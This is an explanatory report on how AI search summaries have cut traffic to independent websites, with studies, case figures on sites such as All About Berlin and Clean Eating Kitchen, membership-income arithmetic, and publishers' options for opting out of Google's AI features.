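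Using AI for part of the work looks less risky. In Law's data, pages with 20% to 50% AI text got two to three times as many impressions as mostly AI-written pages, although Google had indexed fewer of them than of pages with less AI text. A method by He and Govindan for detecting machine-written sites also rarely flagged human writing that AI had polished.

Companies that manage advertising for websites may be stricter than Google about fully generated pages. Raptive removes sites that use AI to produce spam recipes, and told Goodman that it had blocked nearly 600 sites over AI in 2025, when its network had about 6,000. An owner who replaces tested recipes with generated ones could therefore keep the site's visitors but lose the company that sells its advertising.

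## Whether sites with a personal voice have kept their audiences

Some owners of sites with a personal voice argue that AI can't replace them because much of what they publish was not written down anywhere before they found it out. Nicolas Bouliane, who runs All About Berlin, an English-language guide for immigrants to the city, writes in *Notes* that AI "can only report what someone was bothered to write down". He describes his own work as mostly observing, listening and empathising. He gets his information from lawyers and other experts, from interviews with hundreds of readers, and from tools that collect people's experiences at the immigration office.

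An author's judgement and personality give readers another reason to look for their work. Someone who baked better bread by following one baker's advice has a reason to trust that baker's next recipe that they don't have for an anonymous summary.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge in advance, from experience goods, which they can judge only after consuming them. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) applies this distinction to web pages. An AI summary can fully answer what the capital of France is, but not what it is like to live in Paris. For questions of the second kind, a summary might even lead people to the full account.

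If a personal voice helps a site keep its audience, sites with one should have lost fewer search visits than similar sites without one, and their existing readers should have kept coming back. Most of the evidence is about search visits.

### Shepard's two studies

Cyrus Shepard, founder of the search marketing firm Zyppy, tested whether sites with first-hand experience do better in Google and got different results in 2024 and 2026.

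The 2024 study compared 50 sites that gained or lost search visibility between August and December 2023. According to Search Engine Land's *Experience a key factor during Google algorithm updates, analysis finds*, the sites that gained visibility were more likely to show first-hand experience, in the text or through original pictures and video. They also used words such as "I" and "we" more often. The sites that lost visibility were more likely to have stock photographs, affiliate links and advertisements that stay on screen as the reader scrolls.

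This was before AI Overviews launched, so the study can only show what Google's ranking systems favoured at the time, and it is weak evidence even of that. Search Engine Land lists 17 features with strong correlations, including a cookie consent banner, which went with gains but is unlikely to make an article more useful. When a researcher compares that many features across only 50 sites, some will correlate with success by chance.

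Zyppy's *5 Data-Backed Features of Websites Winning Google in 2026*, published by Shepard in April 2026, examines more than 400 sites using estimates of how their Google traffic had changed over 12 months. It reports five traits associated with traffic gains. The last column shows Spearman (rank) correlations.

| Trait | Winning sites with it | Losing sites with it | Correlation with gains |
|---|---|---|---|
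| Offers its own product or service | 70.2% | 34.6% | 0.391 |
| Lets visitors complete their task | 83.7% | 50.2% | 0.381 |
| Has proprietary assets | 92.9% | 57.1% | 0.357 |
| Has a tight topical focus | 75.9% | 61.3% | 0.250 |
| Has a strong brand | 32.6% | 16.1% | 0.206 |

Proprietary assets are things other sites can't easily copy, such as a database or original research. A site has a strong brand if many people search for it by name and those searches supply a good part of its traffic.

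First-hand experience and personal perspective did not correlate with gains. Shepard thinks it more likely that Google built them into its ranking long ago than that it ignores them. If Google had moved sites with these qualities up in 2023, they would already have ranked higher at the start of the 12 months, and a study of changes since then would miss that rise. The 2024 result fits this explanation.

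But the explanation concerns ranking, not AI answers. If a personal voice also protected sites from AI summaries, sites with one should have lost less than others as the summaries spread, and the study should have found a correlation. Shepard suggests a larger study might find one. However, a sample of 400 is usually enough to detect a correlation of about 0.15, so any effect was probably small, unless the study measured experience badly.

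A personal voice may have helped sites keep their audiences. Shepard had to judge which sites showed first-hand experience, which is harder than checking whether a site sells something, and mistakes in such judgements tend to hide a real correlation. A stricter definition of experience might also have revealed a pattern, as it did for topical focus, where Shepard at first found no difference between winners and losers. But trying a second definition after the first has failed makes the 0.250 correlation for topical focus less convincing.

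Search Engine Journal's *What 400 Sites Reveal About Organic Traffic Gains* notes that the traffic figures are third-party estimates and that the correlations are moderate and don't establish causes. The choice of sites is a bigger problem for the question of personal voice. Many came from Lily Ray's analysis of the winners and losers in a December Google update, including Zoom, Newsweek and Business Insider. A hobby site whose traffic held steady all year would have kept its audience, but it probably wouldn't appear in the study because it would be neither a winner nor a loser.

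Sites with more of the five traits were more likely to be winners. The share of winners was 13.5% among sites with none of the traits, 22.0% among those with two, 30.7% with three and 68.1% with four. The invented baking site has a tight focus, and its test results might count as a proprietary asset, which would give it two traits and put it in the 22.0% group. Shepard doubts that adding a small web shop would help, because the winning sites' products were central to their business. One winner, Budget Bytes, looks like other recipe sites but sells a meal-planning subscription.

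Some of what owners call voice may therefore help a site but be classified as something else. A searchable table of results from forty test loaves could count as a proprietary asset, while a well-told story about baking them would count only as first-hand experience.

### All About Berlin

All About Berlin is a good test of the claim because it clearly meets the definition of a site with a personal voice. In *About the author*, Bouliane reports writing every word of the guide and drawing on the experience of settling in Berlin in 2015. The site began in 2017 and became Bouliane's full-time job in 2020.

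According to PPC Land, Bouliane researches a guide by first reading news articles and what people report on social media, then legal texts and court cases. For an official answer, Bouliane writes to all 12 Berlin districts. About six usually reply, and three of the replies contradict each other. Readers can therefore learn from the guides how an office behaves in practice, which may not be on the office's own website.

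The site also has at least three of Shepard's five traits. It keeps to one subject, and about 45 people a day use its tool to fill in the address registration form. It also collects data on waiting times at the immigration office, which has none of its own and uses Bouliane's.

All About Berlin has lost most of its traffic. In August 2025, Bouliane wrote in *I guess I'm an insurance salesman now* that ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries had almost halved the site's traffic. In *AI is killing All About Berlin*, on 26 May 2026, Bouliane put the loss at 70%, later corrected to 75%, and blamed AI Overviews.

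In the August 2026 issue of All About Berlin's newsletter, *What's new in Berlin*, Bouliane wrote that Google took "another 20%" of the traffic in July. If that came on top of the 75% loss, the site has lost 80% in total (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20). But a 20% fall after a 70% loss gives a total of 76% (0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24), so the corrected figure of 75% may already include the July fall.

It is harder to say how much of this AI Overviews caused. PPC Land reports that the steep fall on Bouliane's traffic chart starts at the label "Google AI Overviews go live", which it dates to October 2024, when Google extended the feature to more than 100 countries. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say that Google did not show the summaries by default in the European Union until early 2025. Most readers already in Berlin wouldn't have seen them before then, though people planning a move from elsewhere might have.

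Even if every search that led to the site had shown a summary with the average effect, other causes would have had to remove 58% of the remaining visits to produce a 75% loss (1 − 0.25 / 0.60). The summaries may instead have hurt this site much more than average, which is plausible because someone who wants to know which papers to take to an appointment needs only a short list. Bouliane hasn't published the rankings and click rates that would distinguish between these explanations.

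The case reveals a weakness in the argument for human-voiced sites, because information that is hard to gather can still be easy to summarise. Bouliane needed years of contacts and interviews to find out how Berlin's offices operate, but the result often fits in a few sentences, which Google can summarise once they are online. Bouliane's methods give the site a lead over rival guides, including those written with AI, but they don't make readers click through from Google's summary.

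Bouliane's relationship with readers seems to have helped in other ways. Their donations covered part of the rent in 2025. All About Berlin's *What's new in Berlin* for June 2026 describes an outpouring of support in response to the May post, which also brought coverage in several countries. In July 2026 Bouliane's income was down only about 30%, according to PPC Land's account of an episode of NPR's *The Indicator*. With 75% fewer visits, that would mean each visit earned about 2.8 times as much as before (0.70 / 0.25). Bouliane had negotiated better affiliate rates, so reader loyalty can't explain all of that increase.

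The site is in little danger of disappearing. Hosting is cheap, Bouliane has already paid for the next decade, and there are no plans for a paywall. But Bouliane has postponed work on new guides and is launching another business with a friend. The rules the site covers change, so its value depends on someone having time to update it.

### Sites that did better

Few sites with a personal voice have published figures that show steady or growing traffic. Sip and Feast and Familystyle Food, two recipe sites that the Guardian named in a December 2025 report, do not appear to have released any.

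A personal technology blog, zatoima, grew for a time. Its monthly visits rose 63%, from 10,303 in May 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the US, to 16,836 in October. Visits had dropped 12.2% in May, however, so the rise from April was only about 43%. The author thinks AI at the time struggled to replace articles based on the author's own test systems, such as accounts of specific errors and of how particular versions of database software behave. The author also calls February 2025 the blog's "effective peak", which suggests that the growth didn't last. Google showed far fewer summaries in 2024 than it does now, so the blog faced less competition from them during those months.

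For recipe sites, the type of page may matter more than the author. SISTRIX's *AI Overviews in Germany* estimates that AI Overviews reduce clicks to recipe pages by 1.07%, compared with 7.37% for news and media. SISTRIX attributes the difference to people wanting to follow a recipe step by step, which a summary doesn't let them do. If so, an invented recipe under a fake chef's name would lose as few clicks to summaries as one that a cook has tested for years.

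The German estimate may also be low because Google seldom showed summaries for recipe searches there. English-language food bloggers describe a very different experience. Eb Gargano of Easy Peasy Foodie used to be able to predict when American readers would start looking for turkey instructions and when a Christmas cake recipe would start rising in the search results each year. These patterns broke down in 2025, according to The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025). Gargano's recipes were a decade old and well tested, but experience and a long record were not enough to keep the usual search visits.

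### Reddit after AI Overviews

The best evidence that people still want first-hand accounts comes from Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities on particular subjects. Zhang and colleagues relied on Google's policy on adult material, under which ordinary search results include Reddit's adult communities but AI Overviews can't cite them. If these AI summaries affect Reddit, its general communities should change in ways the adult ones don't.

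The researchers followed 70,683 general and 34,329 adult communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They treated 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, as the starting date.

| Daily average per community | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, general communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Comments, adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
| People commenting, general communities | 53.6 | 60.0 | +6.4 |
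| People commenting, adult communities | 13.0 | 12.7 | −0.3 |

The estimated effect is the change in general communities minus the change in adult ones. This gives 12.6 more comments a day (12.0% of the earlier level) and 6.7 more people commenting (12.4%). The result for people is more convincing because more than a quarter of the effect on comments comes from a decline in the adult communities, which could have had its own causes.

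Small communities had the largest proportional gains. Comments rose by roughly 50% in those with up to about 2,000 subscribers and by 10% in the largest. Zhang and colleagues think the summaries send people to discussions they would otherwise have missed.

The study also used a language model to sort the communities into search goods and experience goods. General communities gained 17.6 comments a day in the experience group and 7.7 in the search group, which seems to support the idea that experience is hard to summarise. But these are absolute gains, so if the experience communities were busier to begin with, their percentage gain may not have been much larger.

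The sorting rule also limits how far the result applies to websites. The model labelled a community a search good if people could get most of its value by reading the posts, without comments or interaction. A personal blog that people read but rarely comment on would therefore count as a search good, even if it drew heavily on the author's experience. This makes the study better evidence about the value of conversation than about the value of one author's voice.

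Even on Reddit, the extra gain for experience communities shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide, which Zhang and colleagues date to August 2025. The extra gain turned slightly negative for the number of comments and fell by 59% for the number of people commenting. The researchers suggest that people could now ask follow-up questions on the search page instead of going to Reddit for more detail.

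Reddit may be a special case. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that AI summaries cite it unusually often, following its data-sharing agreement with Google, even though it doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary search results. Small sites have no such agreement. The researchers also counted comments instead of visits, so Reddit could have gained commenters while losing people who only read, who make up most of a niche site's visitors.

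### Whether readers have moved to forums, video and newsletters

People may still want to hear from other people but have stopped looking for them on independent websites. Reddit's growth fits this, and so does Padilla and colleagues' finding that people who took up chatbots didn't detectably reduce their visits to Reddit.

Google also helped move readers to forums by ranking them higher in its results after 2023 and linking to them in its summaries. Someone who clicks on a Reddit thread because it now appears above a baking blog hasn't necessarily come to prefer forums. To show that readers moved by choice, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare which sites they visit when they don't start from a search.

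There is clearer evidence that some authors have moved, as The Planet D's founders did to YouTube. David Lebovitz, a pastry chef who started a food blog in 1999, switched to a newsletter on Substack, according to Food Blogger Pro's *Why David Lebovitz Switched from Blogging to Substack*. But he already had cookbooks and a readership built over more than two decades, so his move is weak evidence of what a new food writer could achieve.

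Handpicked Berlin, a free newsletter about the city, has more than 14,000 readers by its own count, one of whom praises it because "I can tell a human is behind it". This shows that a personal newsletter about one city can find a sizeable audience, but not whether that audience is growing or whether its readers used to get the same information from websites.

### How a loss of search visits reaches returning readers

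Even very loyal readers don't make a site independent of Google, because many of them first found it through a search. Every site loses some regular readers as their interests change, and it needs new ones to replace them:

returning readers next month = returning readers now × (1 − share who leave) + search visits × share who become regulars

Suppose 1% of the baking site's 48,000 monthly search visits produce a new regular reader, and 5% of the regulars stop visiting each month. The site gains 480 regulars a month, and their number settles at 9,600, where the gains equal the losses. If search visits then fall by 60%, the site gains only 192 a month. The number of regulars slowly falls towards 3,840, even though they leave at the same rate as before.

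A stronger personal voice might halve the share of regular readers who leave. The next table compares the two cases, each starting from a stable number of regulars.

| Share of regulars who leave each month | Fall after one year | Fall after two years | Eventual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 42% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 16% | 27% | 60% |

When a site's readers are more loyal, its number of regulars falls more slowly and is higher at every stage of the decline. But the site eventually loses the same percentage of regulars as one with less loyal readers, unless it finds new readers elsewhere or turns a larger share of its visitors into regulars. If most regulars are still there a year after a big drop in search visits, the site may therefore be only early in a longer decline.

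A site's subject also limits how many people return. Most immigrants register their first address in Berlin only once, so they may have little reason to come back to All About Berlin even if they are grateful to Bouliane. A keen home baker, by contrast, may want a new recipe every week. All About Berlin's loss of traffic therefore doesn't prove that its readers were disloyal.

### Data on returning readers

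No published study seems to have compared returning readers at sites with a personal voice with those at similar sites without a recognisable author. Sites rarely publish how many readers come back or stop visiting, so the percentages in the invented example can't be replaced with real ones.

The available figures are indirect. Shepard measured a site's brand strength by counting people who search for it by name, many of whom presumably know it already. Twice as many winning sites as losing ones had a strong brand. But a brand can come from advertising or a popular product instead of an author's personality, and the examples included large companies such as Zoom. Chartbeat's data on visits from emails and apps come mostly from news sites, and Southern's report on Le Monde concerns a large newspaper.

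There is little more evidence from individual sites. The archive of All About Berlin's *Berlin newsletter* has an edition for every month from December 2025 to October 2026, so Bouliane has a way to reach readers without Google. The archive does not include subscriber numbers, so it is unclear whether that audience held up while search visits collapsed.

Ordinary visitor statistics wouldn't settle whether these sites have kept their readers, even if more owners published them. Analytics software usually identifies a returning reader by a cookie, a small file that the site stores in the browser. Someone who deletes cookies or switches from a laptop to a phone therefore counts as a new visitor. A person who reaches the same site twice through unrelated Google searches counts as a returning one, perhaps without noticing whose site it was. Newsletter open counts are also flawed, since some email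 programs load messages automatically. Clicks from the newsletter to the site would be a better measure, especially if owners reported them for the same group of subscribers from 2023 onwards.

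## Replacing search income with newsletters, memberships and products

Many owners who have lost search traffic try to earn more from the readers they still have. They ask visitors to join an email list and then offer the list a membership, a course or a product. The income this brings is the product of several numbers:

income = visits × share who join the list × share of the list who pay × income per payer

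If 10,000 people visit, 1% of them join the email list and 1% of those pay, the site gains one paying customer. Someone also has to write the emails, answer members' questions and make something worth buying.

### Clean Eating Kitchen

Carrie Forrest, who runs the recipe site Clean Eating Kitchen, has described her attempt to replace search income in unusual detail. She gave most of the figures in a podcast interview for Niche Pursuits, a website about online businesses, which Bauman (2026) summarised in *How Carrie Forrest Is Rebuilding After Losing 80% of Her Traffic*. Food Blogger Pro's *Reinventing a Food Blog After an 80% Traffic Drop*, an interview from earlier that year, adds details of her costs and working hours.

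Forrest chose subjects by how often people searched for them. In 2023 she published almost an article a day, on questions such as how to freeze sweet potatoes, and new articles often reached the top of Google by the next day. The table compares the site's best years with spring 2026. The Amazon figure for the best years is a monthly average for 2022.

| | Best years | Spring 2026 | Change (midpoints) |
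|---|---|---|---|
| Page views a month | nearly 1 million | about 200,000 | −80% |
| Advertising income a month | $20,000–30,000 | $4,000–5,000 | −82% |
| Amazon commissions a month | about $2,900 | $150–200 | −94% |
| Posts published or republished a year | about 350 | about 50 | −86% |

Advertising income fell roughly in line with page views, so RPM fell only slightly, from around $25 to $22.50. Amazon commissions fell much further. The remaining visitors must have bought less through the site's links, or Amazon must have paid less for what they bought.

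Forrest attributes much of the damage to AI Overviews. Her site escaped the September 2023 update, and its traffic began to drop in 2024. But her 80% loss is larger than the average effect of the summaries can explain. Part of it may come from the decline of web stories, a slideshow format that Google used to promote in its results. Forrest made about 400 of them, and they brought in hundreds of thousands of page views a month for two or three years. By around 2023, Google had largely stopped showing them in their old place.

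Forrest has tried several ways to replace the income. Her workshops cost $10 to $20 and attracted perhaps 20 to 30 people, so a typical one brought in about $300. She would have to run 68 of them a month to replace the lost advertising income. An ebook found almost no buyers, and a tip jar raised less than $100 in roughly a year. She concluded that her audience doesn't want to pay for content, so she has avoided paid subscriptions.

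Private affiliate deals have gone better. By working directly with companies whose products suit her readers, Forrest earns commissions of 20% or more, much higher than Amazon's. At 20%, she earns $10 on a $50 sale, so she would need about 2,050 such sales a month to replace the lost advertising income. The interviews don't include the total income from these deals.

Forrest promotes these products through an email list she started in 2014. New subscribers get an automated message every two or three days, and the whole list gets a weekly one. She also makes videos up to a minute long, some of which rank prominently in Google. When she tried AI-generated video, her readers didn't respond well.

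The site once supported about 13 subcontractors, including food photographers and writers, but Forrest has let nearly all of them go. In early 2026 she was working on the site about two hours a day, down from seven, and expected only to break even that year. Cutting costs seems to have done more to keep it going than any of the new income.

### The replacement sum

From midpoint to midpoint, Clean Eating Kitchen lost about $20,500 a month in advertising income. Suppose Forrest sold memberships at $5 a month and fees took 10%:

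members needed = lost income / (price × (1 − fees)) = 20,500 / (5 × 0.90) ≈ 4,560

Actual fees can be higher. The newsletter service Substack takes 10% of each payment, and card processing takes roughly another 2.9% plus $0.30, according to unil.ink's *How to Make Money on Substack in 2026*. That leaves $4.06 of a $5 payment and raises the number of members needed to about 5,060. Charging $10 leaves $8.41 and lowers that number to about 2,440, though fewer people may be willing to pay twice as much.

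The best figures on how many people pay for newsletters come from Beehiiv, another newsletter service, which analysed more than 2,500 paid newsletters on its platform (Tobitt, 2026, *Newsletter market in 2026*). In the median newsletter, 0.62% of subscribers pay, and the median price is $10 a month. Sports newsletters have the highest median share of paying subscribers, at 1.93%.

Substack suggests that 5% to 10% of free subscribers typically become paying ones, but many writers report lower rates, according to Newsletter Circle's *Look what I've found about paid subscription*. A few newsletters exceed that range. The politics newsletter Tangle has 70,000 paying subscribers on a list of 450,000, or 15.6%, according to The Rebooting Show's *Episode 195*.

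| Share of the list that pays | Where the rate comes from | List needed for 4,560 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62% | Beehiiv, median newsletter | 735,000 |
| 1.93% | Beehiiv, median sports newsletter | 236,000 |
| 5% | Substack's suggestion, low end | 91,000 |
| 10% | Substack's suggestion, high end | 46,000 |
| 15.6% | Tangle | 29,000 |

At the median rate, Clean Eating Kitchen would need an email list more than three times the size of its current monthly page views. 4,560 also looks like a very high target compared with Substack's totals. In spring 2025, Substack had just over five million paid subscriptions and more than 50,000 publications earning money, according to the journalism magazine CJR. That is an average of about 100 subscriptions per publication, and the typical publication probably has fewer, because a few very popular ones raise the average.

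Some newsletters convert a much larger share of their free subscribers to paid than others on the same subject. *What paid newsletter economics reveal about subscriber value* (Price, 2026) reports that the median investing newsletter on Beehiiv converts 0.84% of its free subscribers, while the top 10% convert 18.69%. These rates may not apply to other subjects, such as recipes, because readers may pay for an investing newsletter in the hope of making money from it.

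In these data, paying subscribers to food and drink newsletters stay for almost 20 months, the longest of any category, compared with about six months for newsletters about money. Even so, a site with 4,560 members who stay 20 months on average must replace 228 of them every month to keep its membership steady.

Readers can also give up while trying to pay. Nieman Lab (2019) describes a study of publishers in which 9.9% of desktop users who saw the subscription offers completed a purchase. That was five times the rate on mobile devices, which implies a mobile rate of about 2%. Such a low rate is a problem for any site that people mostly read on a phone.

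A few paying members can still make a difference to a small site. The food blog Averie Cooks sells ad-free reading for $6.99 a month. If fees take 10%, each member brings in $6.29, as much as about 315 page views at an RPM of $20. The site loses little ad income, since a member who opens 30 pages a month would have earned it 60 cents. The invented baking site lost $1,250 a month when its page views halved, and about 200 such members would cover that. At Beehiiv's median rate, getting that many would take a mailing list of roughly 32,000 people.

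### How search fills the email list

Many of a site's email subscribers, like its regular readers, first find it through Google. *Organic Channels That Drive the Most Email Signups* (2024), an analysis of 306 websites by the marketing agency NP Digital, found that Google produced more sign-ups than any other unpaid source. About 1.59% of visitors from Google joined an email list, compared with 0.88% of those from Facebook.

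Newsletter lists also supply paying members. The Shorenstein Center's *How today's news publishers can use data, best practices, and test-and-learn tactics* found that people who received a news publisher's emails were five to ten times more likely to subscribe. Some of that difference probably arises because the keenest readers are more likely both to sign up for emails and to pay.

With these rates, the number of members a site can sustain from search is roughly:

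members = monthly search visits × sign-up rate × share who pay × months they stay

The invented baking site had 48,000 search visits a month. At a sign-up rate of 1.59%, about 763 of those visits lead to a newsletter sign-up. If 0.62% of the new subscribers become members and stay for 20 months, the site gains just under five members a month, and membership settles at about 95. As with regular readers, a 60% fall in search visits eventually reduces membership by 60%, to 38. To keep 95 members, the site would have to raise its sign-up rate to almost 4%.

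| Monthly search visits | New email subscribers a month | Members in the long run | Monthly income at $5, less 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,200 | 305 | 38 | $170 |
| 48,000 | 763 | 95 | $430 |
| 200,000 | 3,180 | 394 | $1,770 |
| 1 million | 15,900 | 1,972 | $8,870 |
| 2.3 million | 36,600 | 4,535 | $20,400 |

On these assumptions, Clean Eating Kitchen couldn't have replaced its lost advertising with $5 memberships even if it had kept all its traffic, since it never had more than a million page views a month. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from different kinds of sites, and because Beehiiv's 0.62% is the share of a list that pays at one moment, while the formula requires the share who ever start paying. It also leaves out people who join through social media or a friend's recommendation. But the conclusion would change only if the site did many times better than average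 at one step, or somewhat better at several.

Owners can also diversify into something that depends on Google just as much. The couple behind the travel blog Hecktic Travels built a second site that came to supply up to 30% of their income, according to *State of the Business Address, 2025*. Google traffic brought in 80% of that site's earnings. In the month after Google's March 2024 update, the site's traffic fell to almost half. If its income from Google also halved, the couple lost about 12% of their total income (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50).

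Retro Dodo, a site about old video games, reached about two million readers at its peak and had six staff producing articles, video reviews and books. Google's September 2023 update still devastated it, according to Search Engine Land. In *Retro Dodo Is Evolving!*, Santabarbara now asks readers to become members or leave tips, but the site doesn't appear to have published the results.

### Stereogum's turn to subscriptions

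Stereogum, a music site, has a much larger direct audience than most niche websites. In *Getting Killed By AI*, a post announcing the site's relaunch in 2025, its founder wrote that Google's move to AI search had cut advertising revenue by 70% that year. The post gives no traffic figures for 2025, so readers can't check how much of the loss came from lost visits from Google.

The site had sold memberships since 2020, but before the relaunch advertising still brought in over 90% of its revenue, according to an earlier Stereogum post. If advertising made up exactly 90%, a 70% fall in ad revenue would have cut total revenue by 63%. Even if all the remaining 10% came from members, they would have to pay 7.3 times as much in total to make up the difference.

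Stereogum raised its monthly prices from $5 and $10 to $6 and $11, and added a $99 tier for wealthy fans. Even if nobody cancelled, the increase would bring in at most 20% more from existing members, so the plan depends on finding many new ones. The site put its album of the week, monthly genre columns and commenting behind the paywall. Non-members can read a limited number of articles before they have to register an email address and, eventually, subscribe.

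This lets casual readers see the site and its advertisements before being asked for money. Publishers who simply put a paywall around previously free articles have often lost advertising revenue without gaining enough subscribers, according to Axios' *News companies reverse course on hard subscriptions* (2024).

Stereogum already has millions of monthly readers who come to it directly. It can't count on social media to bring in many more, because even a viral post may generate no visits, as its founder and publisher, Scott Lapatine, said in an interview with Embedded, *My Internet*. In the relaunch, many existing members' card details didn't transfer to the new payment system, so Lapatine had to ask those members to get in touch.

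Stereogum does not appear to have published its membership numbers or subscription revenue since the relaunch, so the outcome is unknown. Figures for larger publishers are not very encouraging. Silberman reports in *Amid falling traffic, publishers are investing in engagement, registration and citations* that search traffic to hundreds of publishers' sites fell by 36%, their total audience by 9% and their revenue by 16%. Silberman works for Piano, which sells subscription software to publishers, and the article doesn't separate subscription revenue from advertising revenue. But revenue fell faster than audience, so any subscription income did not make up for the publishers' other losses.

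### Two businesses that have done well

Political Wire, Taegan Goddard's site for people who follow American politics closely, has run a successful membership program for more than a decade. It has thousands of members, most of whom can choose to pay $8 a month or $80 a year, according to Bauman's *How Taegan Goddard Turned Political Wire's 4 to 5 Million Monthly Visitors* (2026). About 3,420 members paying $80 a year, less 10%, would bring in the $20,500 a month that Clean Eating Kitchen lost, so Political Wire may well earn that much.

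Members get Goddard's own analysis, a site without advertisements, a private podcast and a weekly quiz. Different people value different parts, so a member who tires of one still has a reason to stay. Goddard says only one member has complained about a price increase and suspects the membership is still too cheap. That may be right, but members who dislike a new price can cancel without complaining.

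With 5,000 members and 4.5 million monthly visitors, Political Wire would have about one paying member for every 900 visitors. At that rate, Clean Eating Kitchen would have about 220 members even if each of its 200,000 page views came from a different person. Political Wire's readers are also unusually devoted. Some return as often as eight times a day, and few people need recipes that often.

This audience took years of work to build. Goddard had run the site for almost 16 years before he launched the membership, and by then it had millions of page views a month, according to Owens. He publishes 30 to 50 posts a day, including at weekends and on holiday. Elections bring in new readers every two years, and some stay, which gives the site a source of possible members that a baking site lacks.

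Nina Clapperton's business grew while many bloggers were losing theirs. It brought in $100,000 in revenue in at least one month of each of the past three years, and $150,000 in one month of 2025, according to Bauman's *How Nina Clapperton Built a Content Business With $100K Months After HCU* (2026). (HCU is the helpful content update.) Clapperton works five to ten hours a week and uses AI to format content and reuse old material.

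These are Clapperton's best months. Her main business, She Knows SEO, teaches bloggers how to get search traffic, and the interview doesn't include how much of the revenue comes from teaching. The better comparison for an ordinary niche site is one of her old travel blogs, which still earns about $5,000 a month in affiliate sales. Her main travel site kept performing well after the 2023 update, so she didn't have to recover from a loss like Forrest's.

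One of Clapperton's newer projects shows how an email list can grow without Google. Its TikTok videos reached 500,000 views and led people to a Facebook group, which grew to nearly 30,000 members and produced thousands of email subscribers. If "thousands" means 3,000, about 10% of the group joined the list, far more than the 1.59% of Google visitors in NP Digital's data. Group members have already chosen to follow the subject, so they should be more likely to subscribe. The project still depends on TikTok and Facebook, which can change what they show people, as Google did with web stories.

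### Video and products

Other owners have moved into video, as The Planet D's founders did, but few have published what they earn from it. One exception is the owner who writes the newsletter Niche Safari, who made only $145 in February 2024 after losing most of the income from an earlier niche site. A year later, the writer's monthly income had reached $3,189, including just over $1,000 from YouTube advertisements, according to *February 2025 Income Report* (2025). The earlier site had once added $24,000 a month to the writer's income within a year.

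Part of the recovery came from starting another website. It had 308 articles and earned $1,070 in January 2025, its first full month with Mediavine advertising, according to *January 2025 Income Report* (2025). At the reported RPM of $14, that took about 76,000 page views. Its traffic came from Pinterest and, from September 2024, increasingly from Google, so this income is also at risk if search traffic falls.

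Products can bring in steadier income, and Shepard found that sites with their own products were more likely to gain Google traffic. Niche Pursuits describes two owners who have sold over 28,000 items on Etsy and earn more than $7,000 a month across several platforms. They began with the shop and added the website later. An owner who starts with a website has to add a product later, and may find, as Forrest did with her ebook, that readers who came for free advice don't want to buy anything.

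Selling products also creates new costs. Scammers have used Stereogum's merchandise shop to test stolen credit cards, and the site faced penalty fees when the payments were reversed.

### Why published results look better than typical ones

Beehiiv's figures cover only newsletters that offer paid subscriptions, so they leave out owners such as Forrest, who expected too little demand to try one. The median of 0.62% may therefore be too high for an average site that starts charging. Newsletter Circle found that nearly half of 75,000 newsletters were inactive, as were 24% of the paid ones, and inactive newsletters are unlikely to appear in success stories.

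Some well-known sites report only their successes. The fact-checking site Snopes says its more than 25,000 paying members have kept it in business. This is good evidence that a membership can work for a famous site, but it is little help in estimating how many lesser-known sites have tried the same thing and failed.

Much of the advice on the subject comes from people who sell something to site owners. Member Kitchens, which sells membership software, claims in *How much do food bloggers make?* that food writers who add a membership early stabilise their income faster than those who wait for advertising. The company has sponsored the Food Blogger Pro podcast, according to a Food Blogger Pro newsletter. The same newsletter features a blogger who sold her travel site and built a membership by teaching email marketing. Like Clapperton's teaching business, such a membership can do well because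 other bloggers are struggling, and only a limited number of people can make a living that way.

Forrest told Food Blogger Pro that she wanted to talk about her losses partly because interviews so often feature people at their most successful. For a while, she had stopped listening to blogging podcasts.

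## Blocking, opting out and getting paid for AI use

A site owner can try to stop AI companies from using the site's pages, or charge them for it. Refusing Google was impractical until 2026 because the same crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary search and AI Overviews.

### One crawler for search and AI answers

A site can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch, but crawlers can ignore it. If the baking site used it to block Googlebot, Google couldn't read new articles for its summaries, but it also couldn't rank them properly. The site gets 60% of its visits from search and would lose most of those search visits.

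A milder option was the "nosnippet" tag, which keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews. It also removes the description under the page's ordinary link, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Another Google control, Google-Extended, applied to AI training and the Gemini app but not to AI Overviews.

In June 2026 Google began testing a separate switch in Search Console. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that use it get no links or visits from Google's AI search features, and Google promises not to count the choice against them in its other results. Google started with some UK sites, added some American ones in July, and opened the test to all sites on 31 August.

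| Control | What it stops | Effect on ordinary search results |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Google reading the page for any purpose | Severe |
| "Noindex" tag | The page appearing anywhere in Google Search | The page disappears |
| "Nosnippet" tag | The page's text appearing in AI Overviews | The link loses its description |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models and use in the Gemini app's answers | None |
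| Search Console switch | Links and use as a source in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | None, according to Google |
| Robots.txt rule against another company's crawler | Visits by that crawler, if it obeys | None in Google |

An owner who wants to refuse all of Google's AI uses while staying in search needs both Google-Extended and the Search Console switch. With Google-Extended, a site can't let the Gemini app use its pages as a source without also letting Google train on them.

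Sites that use the switch may also lose their links in Top Stories, Google's row of news links, when that row appears inside an AI Overview. John Shehata of NewzDash, which tracks news sites' visibility, expects this to happen, but Google hasn't confirmed it. The loss would matter more to news publishers than to a baking site.

### The UK order

Google built the switch while Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was preparing to require one. The CMA imposed its order on 3 June 2026 and explains it in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The order has three main parts:

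- Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features and AI training while staying in ordinary search.
- It must explain how it uses their pages and give them figures on how people respond to those pages in AI answers.
- It must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way for the user to reach them.

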